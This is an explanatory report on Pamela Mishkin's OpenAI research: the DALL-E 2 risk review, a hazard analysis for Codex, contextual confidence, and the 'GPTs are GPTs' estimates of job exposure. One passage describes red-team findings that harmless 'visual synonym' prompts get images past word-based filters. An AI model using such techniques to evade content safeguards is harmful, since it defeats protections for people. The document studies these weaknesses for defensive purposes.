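# Pamela Mishkin's work on the risks of generative AI and its effects on jobs

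## Mishkin's career and public statements

Pamela Mishkin is a researcher who has worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, on the risks of generative AI (systems that produce new text, images, code or other media) and its effects on jobs. She is best known for two joint works. The first is OpenAI's 2022 review of the risks of DALL-E 2, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. The second is *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), in which Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Mishkin and Daniel Rock estimated how much US work large language models (LLMs) could affect. LLMs learn from a great deal of text to predict what comes next, and so can write text or code in reply to a prompt.

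The DALL-E 2 review is an early system card, a developer's public account of a system's risks, tests and safeguards. It draws on red teaming, in which people try to make a system fail or cause harm so that its developer can find its weaknesses. The review matters partly because OpenAI published it with the model's first limited release. After OpenAI released GPT-3, its 2020 LLM, some companies had commercial access while scholars were still probing the model for bias. Sandhini Agarwal, a researcher on OpenAI's policy team, told a journalist that the company had let the two "happen in parallel" and that this should perhaps change, according to an article that the AI Incident Database reproduces. The journalist cautiously welcomed OpenAI's new approach with DALL-E 2.

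The title of the 2023 paper is a pun, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton business school's magazine. GPT stands for both "generative pre-trained transformer", the kind of model behind ChatGPT, and "general-purpose technology", economists' term for a technology that spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions, as the steam engine did. *Science* published a version of the paper in 2024, and economists still cite it, as in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (November 2026).

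### Route to OpenAI

Most public information about Mishkin's earlier career comes from her own homepage, which lists her jobs without dates. She earned a bachelor's degree in computer science and mathematics at Williams College and a master's in technology policy at Cambridge. Her first policy jobs were doing economic research at the New York Fed and advising the UK's culture and digital ministry on online advertising. She then led product management at The Whistle, a small start-up that built technology for international human rights groups. The page also lists software work at Google and Lumi Labs, research at the MIT Center for Civic Media and the Berkman Center, and data work at Beacon Research and Digital Divide Data.

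Mishkin says she is interested in making language models safe and fair, "from a technical and policy perspective". Her job title varies by source. In 2021 she called herself a machine learning engineer, and Knowledge at Wharton later described her as a member of OpenAI's technical staff. "Policy researcher" fits the subjects of her best-known papers, but she does not call herself that on her homepage.

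No dated record of her joining or leaving OpenAI has turned up. She had access to GPT-3 by late July 2020, but that doesn't show that she worked there, since OpenAI had begun opening the model to outside developers that June. By 2021 she was calling OpenAI her employer. Her latest dated affiliation with OpenAI is from October 2023, in *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (Jain, Hitzig and Mishkin, 2023), a paper on how people can judge where a message comes from and control where it goes next. Her homepage lists OpenAI as her current employer, but the page has no date, and she may not have updated it.

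Pamela Mishkin, whose homepage gives her full name as Pamela Fine Mishkin, can be confused with Allison Fine Mishkin, another Mishkin at OpenAI. Allison Mishkin leads the company's youth policy and previously worked at Google, according to *Dr. Allison Fine Mishkin*, a biography from the Family Online Safety Institute. Allison Mishkin had no part in the work described here.

### Publications

The bibliography site csauthors.net, on its page *Pamela Mishkin*, credits her with at least eight papers from 2021 to 2023. Several are about building models that handle images. CLIP (2021) learns to match pictures with the words that describe them, GLIDE (2022) makes and edits photorealistic images from a text prompt, and Point-E (2022) turns a prompt into a 3D object made of points. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced Codex, OpenAI's programming model, and *A Hazard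 Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022) covers the dangers of such models. The list also includes *GPTs are GPTs* and *Contextual Confidence*.

The eighth paper describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions better than the original. GPT-3 only continues text, so it may answer a request with more requests like it. The researchers had people write good answers to sample prompts and trained GPT-3 on them. People then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second model to predict those rankings. Finally, they adjusted the language model so that its answers scored well with the second model. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), which Mishkin wrote with seven OpenAI colleagues, reports that developers "overwhelmingly" preferred InstructGPT to the base model. It adds that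 the work began as research on alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend, and not as a commercial project.

The bibliography doesn't show how much of this work was Mishkin's, and the Codex paper alone has dozens of authors. Her role is clearer in *GPTs are GPTs*, where the four authors contributed equally and she was the corresponding author. The csauthors.net list also omits the DALL-E 2 review and anything after 2023, such as *Extending “GPTs Are GPTs” to Firms* (Labaschin, Eloundou and colleagues, 2025), which she wrote with four others and which applies the job estimates to individual companies.

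### The GPT-3 essay

Mishkin's one substantial text as sole author is *Nothing Breaks Like A.I. Heart*, a personal essay published on The Pudding's website in 2021. Prototypr, a design site that recommended the essay, names her as the author. Mishkin gave GPT-3 her draft notes about a relationship with no clear ending to see what endings it would write. The essay works best as a case report on one writer, one model and one story, and it includes a methods note.

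GPT-3 predicts which words should follow a prompt. It had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training, and Mishkin called it the biggest publicly released model of its kind. It continues in the voice of the prompt, so when she gave it a line in her own voice, it kept writing as Pamela. For longer passages, she supplied a few paragraphs of the story and let the model continue. For short phrases, she wrote a headline, such as "Lists of classic Cambridge activities", and added a few examples of what she wanted, a technique known as few-shot learning.

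Readers of the web page can click on marked phrases to swap one version for another. At several points they can also choose an option that changes the plot, though some of these paths end immediately and send the reader back to choose again. Readers can thus compare several continuations of the same passage and see that none is the model's definitive "answer". Mishkin states that she cherry-picked the outputs, partly to illustrate particular points and partly to spare readers toxic text. The essay therefore shows some of what GPT-3 could write, but not its full range or how often it wrote well or badly.

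Some of the failures she reports are mechanical. Because the user requests a set number of words, the model might stop mid-sentence, or reach an ending and then continue with the same characters. It also fell into loops, repeating that someone called and someone did not answer. Mishkin attributes the loops to overfitting, in which a model memorises its training data and treats everything else as if it were similar. That explanation is doubtful for the loops in her essay, because she writes in her methods note that she deliberately lowered the model's "temperature" to produce them. Temperature controls how random the choice of each word is. At a low setting the model almost always picks the most likely word, and once a phrase has occurred twice, a third repetition can easily become the most likely continuation. She used settings between 0.7 and 0.9 for her other outputs.

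Mishkin could not reliably steer the model. She could not get it to mention the song "American Boy" where she wanted it, and when she put the film *You've Got Mail* in a prompt, she got *Sleepless in Seattle* back. Her larger complaint is that everything GPT-3 produces is in a sense cliché, because it all derives from earlier writing. The model struggled with any story more complicated than a couple meeting and parting. A few of its endings came close enough to her experience to give some comfort, but "they still weren't true", and she wrote the ending herself.

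Her author's note is the most original part, because it concerns how the model affected her prose. When an output went wrong, she cut details and nuance from the prompt until the model followed the plot. Her sentences became repetitive and fell back on stock phrases. "Over time and drafts, the inputs and outputs converge," she wrote, so she thought that even citing every use of the model would not cover its influence. This is one writer's impression, with no earlier drafts for comparison, and she admits that she could not tell whether GPT-3 had picked up her style or she had picked up its habits. Still, this influence is a real difficulty for anyone who wants writers to label AI text, because a label cannot mark the words a writer chose after hours of reading a model's output.

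Mishkin also warned that GPT-3, her employer's product, had absorbed the toxicity of the online forums in its training data, and that such biases do real harm once a model is in public use. She referred readers to the well-known critique of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues and to the original GPT-3 paper, and wrote that there was "significant work to do".

### Joint statements on misuse and jobs

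Mishkin's public statements after the essay were made jointly with others. On March 3, 2022, OpenAI published the post on safety and misuse, which has eight authors, with Miles Brundage listed first. Its main finding was that people abused GPT-3 in ways the company had not prepared for. OpenAI had worried most about political influence operations. Because earlier operations had relied on people writing long misleading texts, it capped the length of the model's output. A pilot study then found that the caps had little effect on violations of its rules, and the authors came to think that short posts boosting misleading content might be the greater risk. By then, the company had stopped hundreds of actors from misusing the model, including some who used it for spam about dubious medical products or to role-play racist fantasies. The post does not break these cases down by type, so outsiders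 cannot check how common each kind of abuse was.

The same authors reported "massive productivity improvements" in work such as copywriting and summarising, which had sometimes contributed to job losses and sometimes to new jobs. They said they did not know the net effect. Mishkin had earlier co-authored *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which proposed in an appendix to measure Codex's effects on wages, productivity and the barriers to entering the programming profession.

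*A Research Agenda for Assessing the Economic Impacts of Code Generation Models* (Manning, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022), published on the same day as the misuse post, set out a fuller plan to study how Codex affected productivity, employment, skills, competition between firms, consumer prices and inequality. Mishkin contributed equally with Manning and was the corresponding author, so among the joint texts of 2022 this one is a fairly good guide to the work she wanted done.

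The paper mainly argues that economic harm belongs within AI safety. It judged that Codex, which solved 28.8% of a sample of programming problems, did not threaten large-scale disruption, but that later models might. A sudden fall in demand for workers could put people out of work, and earlier research had linked job loss to lasting cuts in earnings, worse health and lower educational attainment among the workers' children. Across whole societies, sharp falls in demand for labour had coincided with unrest. The paper therefore recommends that developers study such effects before releasing stronger systems, as they would study other hazards. It describes projected economic impacts as one of many criteria for deciding whether and when to release a model, which leaves open how much harm would justify withholding one.

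Manning and colleagues suggested giving Codex to randomly chosen workers, teams or firms and comparing them with the rest. They also suggested tracking job advertisements over time and called for better datasets that match the tasks in a job with what a model can do. *GPTs are GPTs* took up something close to this last idea a year later. Its results can therefore only indicate how a tool might affect people's work, not measure how it did, as an experiment would.

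The authors also held that AI developers should support outside researchers instead of keeping such studies in-house. They had good reason, since OpenAI decided who could use Codex and for what, and had an obvious interest in the findings. In a companion post (OpenAI, 2022), Manning, Mishkin and Eloundou invited PhD-level researchers to apply and mentioned free use of the models and places in red-teaming exercises as possible support. They saw "little immediate risk of widespread technological unemployment" but expected the effects to vary widely between types of workers. The post is dated March 2022 but mentions ChatGPT, which came out that November, so OpenAI must have revised at least part of it later.

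Rock discussed *GPTs are GPTs* on Wharton's radio programme when the paper drew attention. Knowledge at Wharton reported him as saying, "I don't think job losses should be our operating model," and he called much of the talk about LLMs and labour alarmist. Those are Rock's opinions, not a joint position of the four authors. No interview, talk, essay or post in which Mishkin speaks for herself alone has come to light since the 2021 essay, under her name or her handle, ManlikeMishap.

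## Reviews of the risks of image, code and text generators

In 2022 and 2023, Mishkin and several groups of co-authors tried three methods of identifying risks from generative models. OpenAI had outside experts probe the image generator DALL-E 2. Mishkin and her co-authors adapted hazard analysis, a method from safety engineering, to assess the programming model Codex. For AI-made messages, she and two others argued from theory about what people need to communicate with confidence. None of these methods measures how often harm occurs in use.

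### How OpenAI reviewed DALL-E 2

Mishkin wrote *DALL·E 2 Preview - Risks and Limitations* (April 2022) with Lama Ahmad, Miles Brundage and other OpenAI colleagues. In February 2022, before the release, OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to red team DALL·E 2, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). One of their main suggestions was to give only trusted users access at first. OpenAI followed this advice and limited access in the first weeks to about 400 people, who were staff, board members and hand-picked academics and artists. They could not use the pictures commercially. Ahmad later told the broadcaster KQED that the outside researchers had helped develop the safeguards and check that they worked.

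A red team needs only one example to prove that a failure is possible, but its results cannot show how common the failure is, because its members deliberately look for failures and most users do not.

### What the reviewers found

OpenAI had removed the most explicit pictures from the training data, and its filters blocked prompts that broke its rules. But a prompt filter checks only the words. The authors used the term "visual synonyms" for harmless words that produce a picture resembling forbidden content. Their example, which Cybernetic Forests' *The Freudian CLIP* repeats, was "a horse sleeping in a pool of ketchup", which can produce what looks like a mutilated animal.

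Explicit pictures could also appear when nobody wanted them. The paper called this "spurious content", as when a user asks for toys and gets real guns. It acknowledged that accidents are hard to tell apart from deliberate tricks. A list of banned words would not separate a request for a person eating an eggplant, which is innocent, from one for a person putting a whole eggplant into her mouth, which may not be.

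The findings on stereotypes drew the most attention. When a prompt named only an occupation, the model filled in the rest from patterns in its training data. "Lawyer" mostly produced white-looking men in Western dress, "builder" produced men and "flight attendant" produced women. Blocking prompts doesn't prevent these failures because, unlike requests for explicit content, the prompts break no rules.

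DALL-E 2 could edit photographs as well as make new pictures, and Mishkin and her co-authors thought people might use this for harassment. Someone could add meat to a vegetarian's plate, remove a person's religious clothing, or insert a stranger holding hands with somebody's spouse. Filters and moderators would struggle to catch such edits because the picture looks harmless to anyone who does not know the person in it.

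The authors also expected people to use the model for disinformation. They wrote that deceptive images could "affect how people perceive the authenticity of content more generally", a line quoted in the AI Incident Database's record of the document. In other words, once convincing fakes are common, people may start to doubt real photographs too.

The DALL-E 2 review found that the model could draw trademarked logos and copyrighted characters. In a post about the model's training data, OpenAI also described testing whether it copied its training pictures outright, using 50,000 prompts taken from the data. The test found a few hundred copies, almost all of them simple graphics, and all with many near-duplicates in the dataset. Removing near-duplicates shrank the dataset by almost a quarter, and a model trained on what remained copied nothing in the same test. This is a strong result, but only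 for copying, because a model that never reproduces a training picture can still draw a famous cartoon character in a new pose.

Mishkin and her co-authors discussed jobs briefly. They expected DALL-E 2 to speed up work such as photo editing and stock photography, which might displace designers, photographers, models and artists but might also make new kinds of art possible. They did not estimate either effect. Ahmad told KQED about the benefits, emphasising that people can now make images without knowing Photoshop.

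### How a filter for sexual images removed women

OpenAI made another problem worse by filtering sexual and violent pictures out of its training data. It wanted to exclude them partly because sexual images do disproportionate harm to women. The company trained classifiers, programs that sort images into categories, and had people label the difficult cases. It set the classifiers to discard nearly every bad image, even if they also discarded many good ones. OpenAI reasoned that it could always train a model on more images later but could not easily remove what the model had already learned. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the discarded images did not break the rules.

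To see the effect of filtering, OpenAI trained one version of GLIDE, an earlier image model, on the full data and another on the filtered data. The filtered version produced less explicit content, as intended. However, when prompted with "a ceo", the full version produced mostly images of men, and the filtered version produced almost only men. OpenAI suspected that the filters had discarded more pictures of women because the dataset showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers might also have been biased. Word counts from the captions supported this, as filtering had cut the frequency of "woman" by 14% but of "man" by only 6%.

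OpenAI's remedy was to make some of the remaining images count for more in training. Suppose a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes half of the cats and three-quarters of the dogs. Cats now outnumber dogs two to one, and counting each dog twice restores the balance. For the real data, OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the full dataset or the filtered one, and used its answer to set the weight:

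weight = P(full dataset | image) / P(filtered dataset | image)

If the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the full dataset, the image's weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Such an image resembles those the filter tended to discard, so counting it four times makes up for the missing ones. OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier weak, because a powerful one might learn the filter's own rule. With the weights applied, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" both came within about 1% of their original levels.

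The method corrects only the bias that the filter introduced. It aims to match the full dataset, and a model trained on the full dataset already produced mostly male CEOs. OpenAI also tested the method on GLIDE and on captions, so the figures do not show how many women DALL-E 2 itself depicted. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI loosened the broad filters and added narrower ones for graphic sexual and hateful images. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), this left more training data and reduced the bias against images of women, which suggests that the original filters were broader than necessary.

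### Later fixes and figures on use

In July 2022 OpenAI introduced a fix for stereotypes that applied whenever a prompt, such as "firefighter", described a person without giving race or gender. In OpenAI's internal tests, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. OpenAI also rejected uploaded photographs with realistic faces and attempts to depict public figures, which made the harassment in the review's examples harder to carry out.

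OpenAI did not at first explain how the diversity fix worked, but users soon guessed. Richard Zhang of Adobe Research asked for a person holding a sign but left out what the sign said, and the model drew a Black woman whose sign read "BLACK". OpenAI then told New Scientist, for *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image* (2022), that it added a race and gender to such prompts, with weights based on the world's population. Sandra Wachter of Oxford University called the fix "a sticking plaster". Her criticism was fair, since the model itself had not changed and would presumably have produced the same kinds of images as before without the added words. Still, the fix did change the pictures for a user who asked for a firefighter. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute made the stronger complaint that such secrecy makes it hard for the public to judge how biased a model is.

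*DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) provides the closest thing to a measurement of misuse. It reported in May 2022 that users had made more than 3 million images. Fewer than 0.05% of the images they downloaded or shared publicly were flagged as possible breaches of OpenAI's content policy, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flags. This amounts to fewer than 15 confirmed breaches per 100,000 downloaded or shared images.

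The number is low, but it comes from users whom OpenAI had chosen and asked not to share realistic images with faces. It also leaves out breaches that nobody noticed and harms that break no rule, such as the stereotyped lawyers. The preview soon became a poor guide to ordinary use. OpenAI allowed commercial use from July, and OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) reported that users were creating more than 2 million images a day in September, enough to match the total reported in May every day and a half.

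### The case against releasing it

Some experts thought OpenAI should not have released DALL-E 2 even to 400 people. According to Vox, they argued that developers already knew such models were biased and did not know how to fix the problem, so they should have given ethics research time to catch up. Helen Ngo, a researcher affiliated with Stanford, pointed out that the field did not even have standard ways to measure bias.

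Brundage, then OpenAI's head of policy research, replied that limited use brings out problems that nobody can foresee. It was "valuable to get in contact with reality," he said. Later experience partly supports him. An early trial of DALL-E 3, for instance, turned up nudity in medical images, and OpenAI used such cases to improve the system. But his reply justifies a small trial as a way to find unknown problems, and the critics were talking about known ones. OpenAI had not needed a release to discover the stereotypes, which it documented in April. It introduced a fix in July, after reports from early users had helped it to design and test the change.

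Brundage also said that some researchers wanted to release the model because competitors were catching up. According to the review, even a harmless preview could lead others to invest more in similar technology. Limiting access to the model does not reduce that risk, because competitors can still see the images it produces.

### What persists in later system cards

OpenAI has kept much of the 2022 approach. According to its *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), OpenAI had outside red teamers test Sora 2, its video generator, and at first gave people access by invitation. Sexual content, violence and deception are still among the main concerns. OpenAI blocked videos of real people who had not opted in, to protect them from fakes.

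The biggest change is in the filtering. OpenAI now checks the finished image as well as the prompt, which is a direct way to catch visual synonyms. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, from April 2026, reports a test using prompts designed to produce forbidden images. In the standard mode, 685 of 3,112 results broke OpenAI's rules. The prompt check alone would have caught 77% of those, the image check 87%, and the two together 96%. The card also describes a concern that was not raised about DALL-E 2. An expert judged that a few images, such as infographics, were accurate enough to help a novice make dangerous biological substances, so OpenAI added filters for such images.

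Images 2.5, the successor from September 2026, has two versions. The better one let a forbidden image through for 1.09% of hostile prompts, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) notes that this difference is not statistically significant and that the test does not reflect ordinary use. These cards give far more numbers than the 2022 review, but the numbers measure how well the filters work under attack.

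All three are also narrower, omitting demographic bias, copyright and jobs, which the 2022 review discussed. Omitting bias, at least, is hard to justify by progress on the problem. The OECD's *Generative AI Tools Produce Racist and Sexist Stereotypes in Australian Imagery* (2025) reports that Curtin University researchers found leading image tools, including DALL-E 3, still produced racist and sexist stereotypes of Australians. A filter that checks for forbidden images will not catch a stereotype that appears only across many acceptable ones.

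### A hazard analysis for code

Mishkin and Heidy Khlaaf, then also at OpenAI, were the primary authors of *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*. Engineers use hazard analysis to list what could go wrong with a system and decide which dangers to deal with. They normally know what the system can do and how it fails, but nobody knew this well enough about Codex, so the authors began by grading its abilities.

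Earlier measures were mostly based on the finished code, for example on the number of paths a program can take. Mishkin and her co-authors instead graded the request by how hard it is to understand and carry out. A request is harder if it describes only the purpose of a system and leaves the design to the programmer. It is also harder if the program must keep track of many variables, reason about past and future states, run several processes at once or stop secret information from leaking.

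Codex could usually relate two or three variables but struggled with four or more. It could prevent division by zero in a short program, but it failed every test that involved coordinating simultaneous processes, and it could not come close to turning the requirements for an aircraft into code. It did better on common exercises than on unusual ones of similar difficulty. The grades are descriptive rather than numerical, and an expert has to interpret the model's answers, so two experts might well grade them differently.

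With these results in hand, the authors listed hazards from several sources, including the uses of the model, its design, the law, security and the economy. For each hazard they described what might trigger it and what would follow, then rated its severity and its probability. The two ratings determine what the developer should do:

| Severity | Frequent | Probable | Occasional | Remote | Improbable |
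|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Stop and fix | Stop and fix | Stop and fix | Senior managers decide | Acceptable after review |
| Critical | Stop and fix | Stop and fix | Senior managers decide | Senior managers decide | Acceptable after review |
| Major | Stop and fix | Senior managers decide | Senior managers decide | Acceptable after review | Acceptable after review |
| Minor | Acceptable after review | Acceptable after review | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

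In one worked example, code assumes there are only two genders, so an application misgenders people. The authors rated this harm critical and probable, which means the developer should stop and fix it. They judged that usage rules, blocked outputs, documentation and better training data would reduce its likelihood to occasional, which leaves the decision to senior managers. Developers then have to check that the controls work, for instance by red teaming.

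The authors often had no data on probability, so they based the ratings on judgement, and some ratings are hard to follow. They define critical discriminatory harm as harm that may put several people in hospital, but do not explain how the misgendering example would do so. They rated the severity of people using Codex to help build weapons as catastrophic and expected limits on the number of requests to reduce it to major, although such limits might make a weapon harder to build but not less deadly.

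Even so, the method requires developers to write down their reasons, so others can dispute each one. Readers can also tell from those reasons when a rating is out of date. The authors rated the weapons hazard improbable only because Codex could not handle large systems, so a more capable model would need a new rating.

### Contextual confidence

Jain and colleagues consider communication in general, including voice scams and fake personas. They define the context of a message as the "who, why, where, when, and how" of the exchange, as distinct from its content. People have contextual confidence when they can identify a message's true context and protect what they say from reuse outside its intended setting.

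The authors treat these abilities together because, they argue, people cannot agree on rules for protecting a context that they cannot identify, and identifying it may be useless if they cannot protect it. In a scam call that uses a cloned voice, for example, the person who answers cannot identify the caller, and the scammer may have made the clone from recordings that the real speaker meant for friends. Discussions of AI often treat the first problem as one of authenticity and the second as one of privacy.

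They sort the possible responses into two groups. Containment strategies try to restore context where the internet and AI have eroded it. One example is Community Notes, which adds context to misleading posts on the social network X. Mobilization strategies use the arrival of generative AI to set higher expectations than before. These include relational passwords, which let people who know each other confirm who is speaking, much as a family might agree on a secret word for emergency calls.

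The boundary between the groups is not always clear. The authors class records of where content came from as containment and watermarking as mobilization, yet OpenAI uses both in ChatGPT Images 2.5 to help people recognise AI-made images. The theory is more useful for showing that fakes and privacy are connected, and for laying out the options, than for choosing among them, because it offers no evidence on which strategies work. The authors also concentrate on setting norms and leave most of the work on enforcement for later, although scammers who use cloned voices have no reason to follow norms.

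## How "GPTs are GPTs" estimated the work that AI could affect

*GPTs are GPTs* estimates how much of Americans' work could go much faster with an LLM. The authors took written descriptions of the tasks in each occupation, had people and GPT-4 (then OpenAI's newest model) judge whether an LLM could help with each task, and combined the judgements into scores for each occupation. The results depend heavily on who made the judgements and how the authors combined them.

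### Tasks and labels

The descriptions come from O\*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. "GPTs are GPTs" uses a version with 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks, each tied to one occupation. This version also has 2,087 "detailed work activities", which are more general and can appear in several occupations. Because O\*NET describes American jobs, "GPTs are GPTs" warns against applying the results to other countries.

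"GPTs are GPTs" counts a task as exposed if an LLM, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it takes at equal quality. Quality is equal if the person who receives the work would not notice or care that an LLM had helped. The paper calls the 50% threshold "somewhat arbitrary". The researchers chose it because annotators could easily interpret it, and they expected real time savings to be smaller than the labels imply.

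Each task or activity gets one of three labels. E0 means no exposure, as with repairing faulty products, which is manual work. E1 means that an LLM alone could halve the time the task takes, as with translating a text or summarising a medium-length document. E2 means that an LLM alone would not halve the time but that extra software could, such as a tool that searches a company's own files. The annotators also used a fourth label, E3, for tasks that need image abilities, but "GPTs are GPTs" merged it with E2 in the analysis.

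The line between E1 and E2 is not always clear. The instructions label an allergist's task of prescribing medication as E2 because the model can suggest diagnoses but a doctor must still decide. This explains why a doctor should stay involved, but not what extra software would halve the time.

### Who did the labelling

Human annotators mostly labelled activities, and the authors derived the labels for tasks from these. The authors labelled the activities that clearly required physical work, and contractors labelled the rest, along with some individual tasks. The contractors knew what LLMs could do because they had reviewed the output of OpenAI's models, but they did not come from a wide range of occupations. The authors acknowledge that this may have biased the labels and that people who do the jobs would be better judges.

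Most annotators also did not know which occupations an activity belonged to. "Execute sales or other financial transactions", for example, covers both a casino cashier who cashes cheques in person and an online merchant who emails confirmations. An LLM could plausibly help the merchant far more than the cashier, but a single label for the activity cannot show that difference. "GPTs are GPTs" collected extra labels for specific tasks where disagreement was large.

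GPT-4 labelled each task paired with its occupation, using slightly different instructions. The researchers had adjusted those instructions to bring GPT-4's answers closer to a sample of their own labels, so its labels are not a fully independent check on the human judgements.

OpenAI had an interest in the result. Three of the four authors worked there, its contractors and its model supplied most of the labels, and the paper concludes that products like OpenAI's could matter throughout the economy. This doesn't make the labels wrong, and outsiders can examine them. For instance, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) compare GPT-4's labels with those of newer models task by task in *Who Counts as Exposed?*.

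### From labels to scores

The authors combined the labels into three scores for each occupation. If E1 and E2 stand for the shares of its tasks with those labels, the scores are:

alpha = E1

beta = E1 + 0.5 × E2

zeta = E1 + E2

Alpha counts only what an LLM can do alone. Zeta also counts tasks that need extra software, as if all of that software existed. Beta counts those tasks at half weight because building the software takes further investment.

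A hypothetical occupation with ten equally important tasks, of which two are E1, four are E2 and four are E0, has an alpha of 0.2, a beta of 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, and a zeta of 0.6. Six of the ten tasks have an exposed label, so more than half of the job is exposed by zeta, but not by beta. When the paper reports that half of an occupation's tasks are exposed on the beta score, the occupation has a beta of 0.5, which is also the score it would have if all its tasks were E2.

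Beta is the default score in "GPTs are GPTs" and the source of the paper's best-known figures, but the half credit it includes for some tasks is a convention. Mouchel and colleagues call the weight on those tasks a choice "that no data can settle", and find that it determines whether their own index yields more or fewer exposed workers than the 2023 index. Rock told the podcast hosts Benzell and Fradkin that he likes beta more than his co-authors do.

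For most occupation scores, "GPTs are GPTs" gave the tasks that O\*NET calls "core" twice the weight of "supplemental" ones, and for some results it weighted all tasks equally. Neither method measures how much time a task takes or how much it matters. The paper notes that this produces some odd results, such as fairly high exposure for barbers, although using O\*NET's importance ratings did not change the overall findings much.

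A more basic problem is that a job may not be a simple sum of its tasks. Some tasks depend on others, and a list of tasks can leave out skills that people need but rarely write down. "GPTs are GPTs" concedes that if tasks are a poor description of most work, its analysis "would largely be invalidated".

### The 2023 estimates

To extend its estimates from occupations to workers, "GPTs are GPTs" used employment and wage figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. These figures mostly leave out the self-employed, undocumented workers and people in informal jobs.

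The most quoted result of "GPTs are GPTs" is that about 80% of US workers are in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and about 19% are in occupations with at least half exposed. Both figures use beta. "GPTs are GPTs" does not specify alongside these figures whether they use the human or GPT-4 labels, but it treats the human labels as its main results. The other well-known figures are shares of tasks, not workers. About 15% of tasks are exposed to an LLM alone, rising to between 47% (human labels) and 56% (GPT-4 labels) when additional software is included.

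| Score | Average task score, human labels | Average task score, GPT-4 labels | Workers in occupations at least half exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 0.15 | 0.14 | 3% |
| Beta | 0.31 | 0.35 | 19% |
| Zeta | 0.47 | 0.56 | 49% |

"GPTs are GPTs" explicitly bases the alpha and zeta figures in the last column on human labels. The share of workers in highly exposed occupations ranges from 3% to 49% depending on the score, a much larger difference than the one between human and GPT-4 labels in the other columns. Citing only the 19% figure omits this range, and that figure is a middle estimate that depends on the half credit for software.

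### Which jobs scored highest

Exposure generally rises with pay and education, though there are many exceptions. O\*NET sorts occupations into five "job zones" by how much preparation they require. On human labels, the average beta is 0.06 in the lowest zone, which includes dishwashers, and 0.47 in the fourth, which includes database administrators and graphic designers. It falls to 0.43 in the highest zone, which includes lawyers and pharmacists. Rock told Knowledge at Wharton that the link with wages surprised him, because people had tended to think lower-paid work, such as clerical jobs, was more exposed to automation. Exposure has little relation to how many people an occupation employs.

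Human annotators gave the highest alpha scores to interpreters and translators (77%) and survey researchers (75%). GPT-4 gave mathematicians 100%, and Rock told Benzell and Fradkin that Mishkin had received angry emails from mathematicians about their rating. Thirty-four occupations, including stonemasons, short-order cooks and athletes, had no exposed tasks on any measure.

"GPTs are GPTs" also tested which skills go with exposure. Occupations that rely on programming and writing scored higher, while those that rely on science and critical thinking scored lower. The analysis estimates the effect of each skill while holding the others constant, so a scientist's job can still score highly if it involves enough writing and programming. This could explain why the 2024 version of the paper, according to Tech Brew (2024), found "scientists and researchers" to be the most exposed group of jobs.

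Exposure was high in data processing, other information services and hospitals, and low in manufacturing, farming and mining. "GPTs are GPTs" found no clear link between an industry's exposure and its productivity growth since 2012, and presented this as mildly good news. If LLMs mainly helped industries whose productivity was already growing fast, services that improve slowly could become ever more expensive by comparison, a problem economists call Baumol's cost disease. The finding is only a hint, since exposure indicates where productivity could rise and doesn't predict whether it will.

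As a check, "GPTs are GPTs" compared its scores with older measures of exposure to software, robots and AI. Together with wages, those measures explained roughly 60% to 72% of the variation in the new scores. Occupations with more exposure to robots or more routine manual work scored lower, as one would expect for a technology that handles text. One older AI measure was mostly unrelated to the new scores, and Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's estimates of which jobs computers could take over were slightly negatively correlated with them. The comparison makes the new scores look plausible but cannot confirm them, because the older measures are also predictions.

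### How far people and GPT-4 agreed

Human and GPT-4 labels matched for 81% of tasks on alpha and 82% on zeta, but the agreement on zeta was much further above chance. Only about 15% of tasks are E1, so two labellers who picked that many tasks at random would agree about 75% of the time on alpha, mostly on tasks that neither picked. On zeta, chance agreement would be only about 50%. The correlation between human and GPT-4 labels was also weaker on alpha (0.22) than on zeta (0.65), where 1 would be perfect agreement.

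People and GPT-4 thus largely agreed on which tasks an LLM could speed up with extra software, but hardly agreed on which it could speed up alone. Their alpha averages were nearly identical, at 15% and 14%, even though they often picked different tasks. Agreement improves for whole occupations, where mistakes on individual tasks can cancel out, so the averages for broad groups of workers are more trustworthy than the label on any one task.

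"GPTs are GPTs" describes a few kinds of task that the labellers tended to find hard to rate. In some, such as meetings and negotiations, an LLM would help only if several people changed their habits. Others involve decisions or counselling, where rules or norms call for a human. Still others, such as making reservations, already have software that does them. The right label in all these cases depends partly on how people and organisations behave, which a rubric about time savings cannot determine.

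GPT-4's answers also depended on the wording of its instructions. A slightly different version lowered the average beta score across 750 occupations from 0.33 to 0.26. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) found that changing only the temperature, the setting for randomness, changed more than 20% of newer models' labels. They did not test GPT-4, so its figure could differ.

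### Why the 2024 figures look different

The *Science* version of *GPTs are GPTs* estimates that roughly 1.8% of jobs could have more than half their tasks affected by LLMs with "simple interfaces and general training". That share rises to just over 46% when current and likely future software is included. These figures might seem to be a drastic change from the 19% estimated in 2023.

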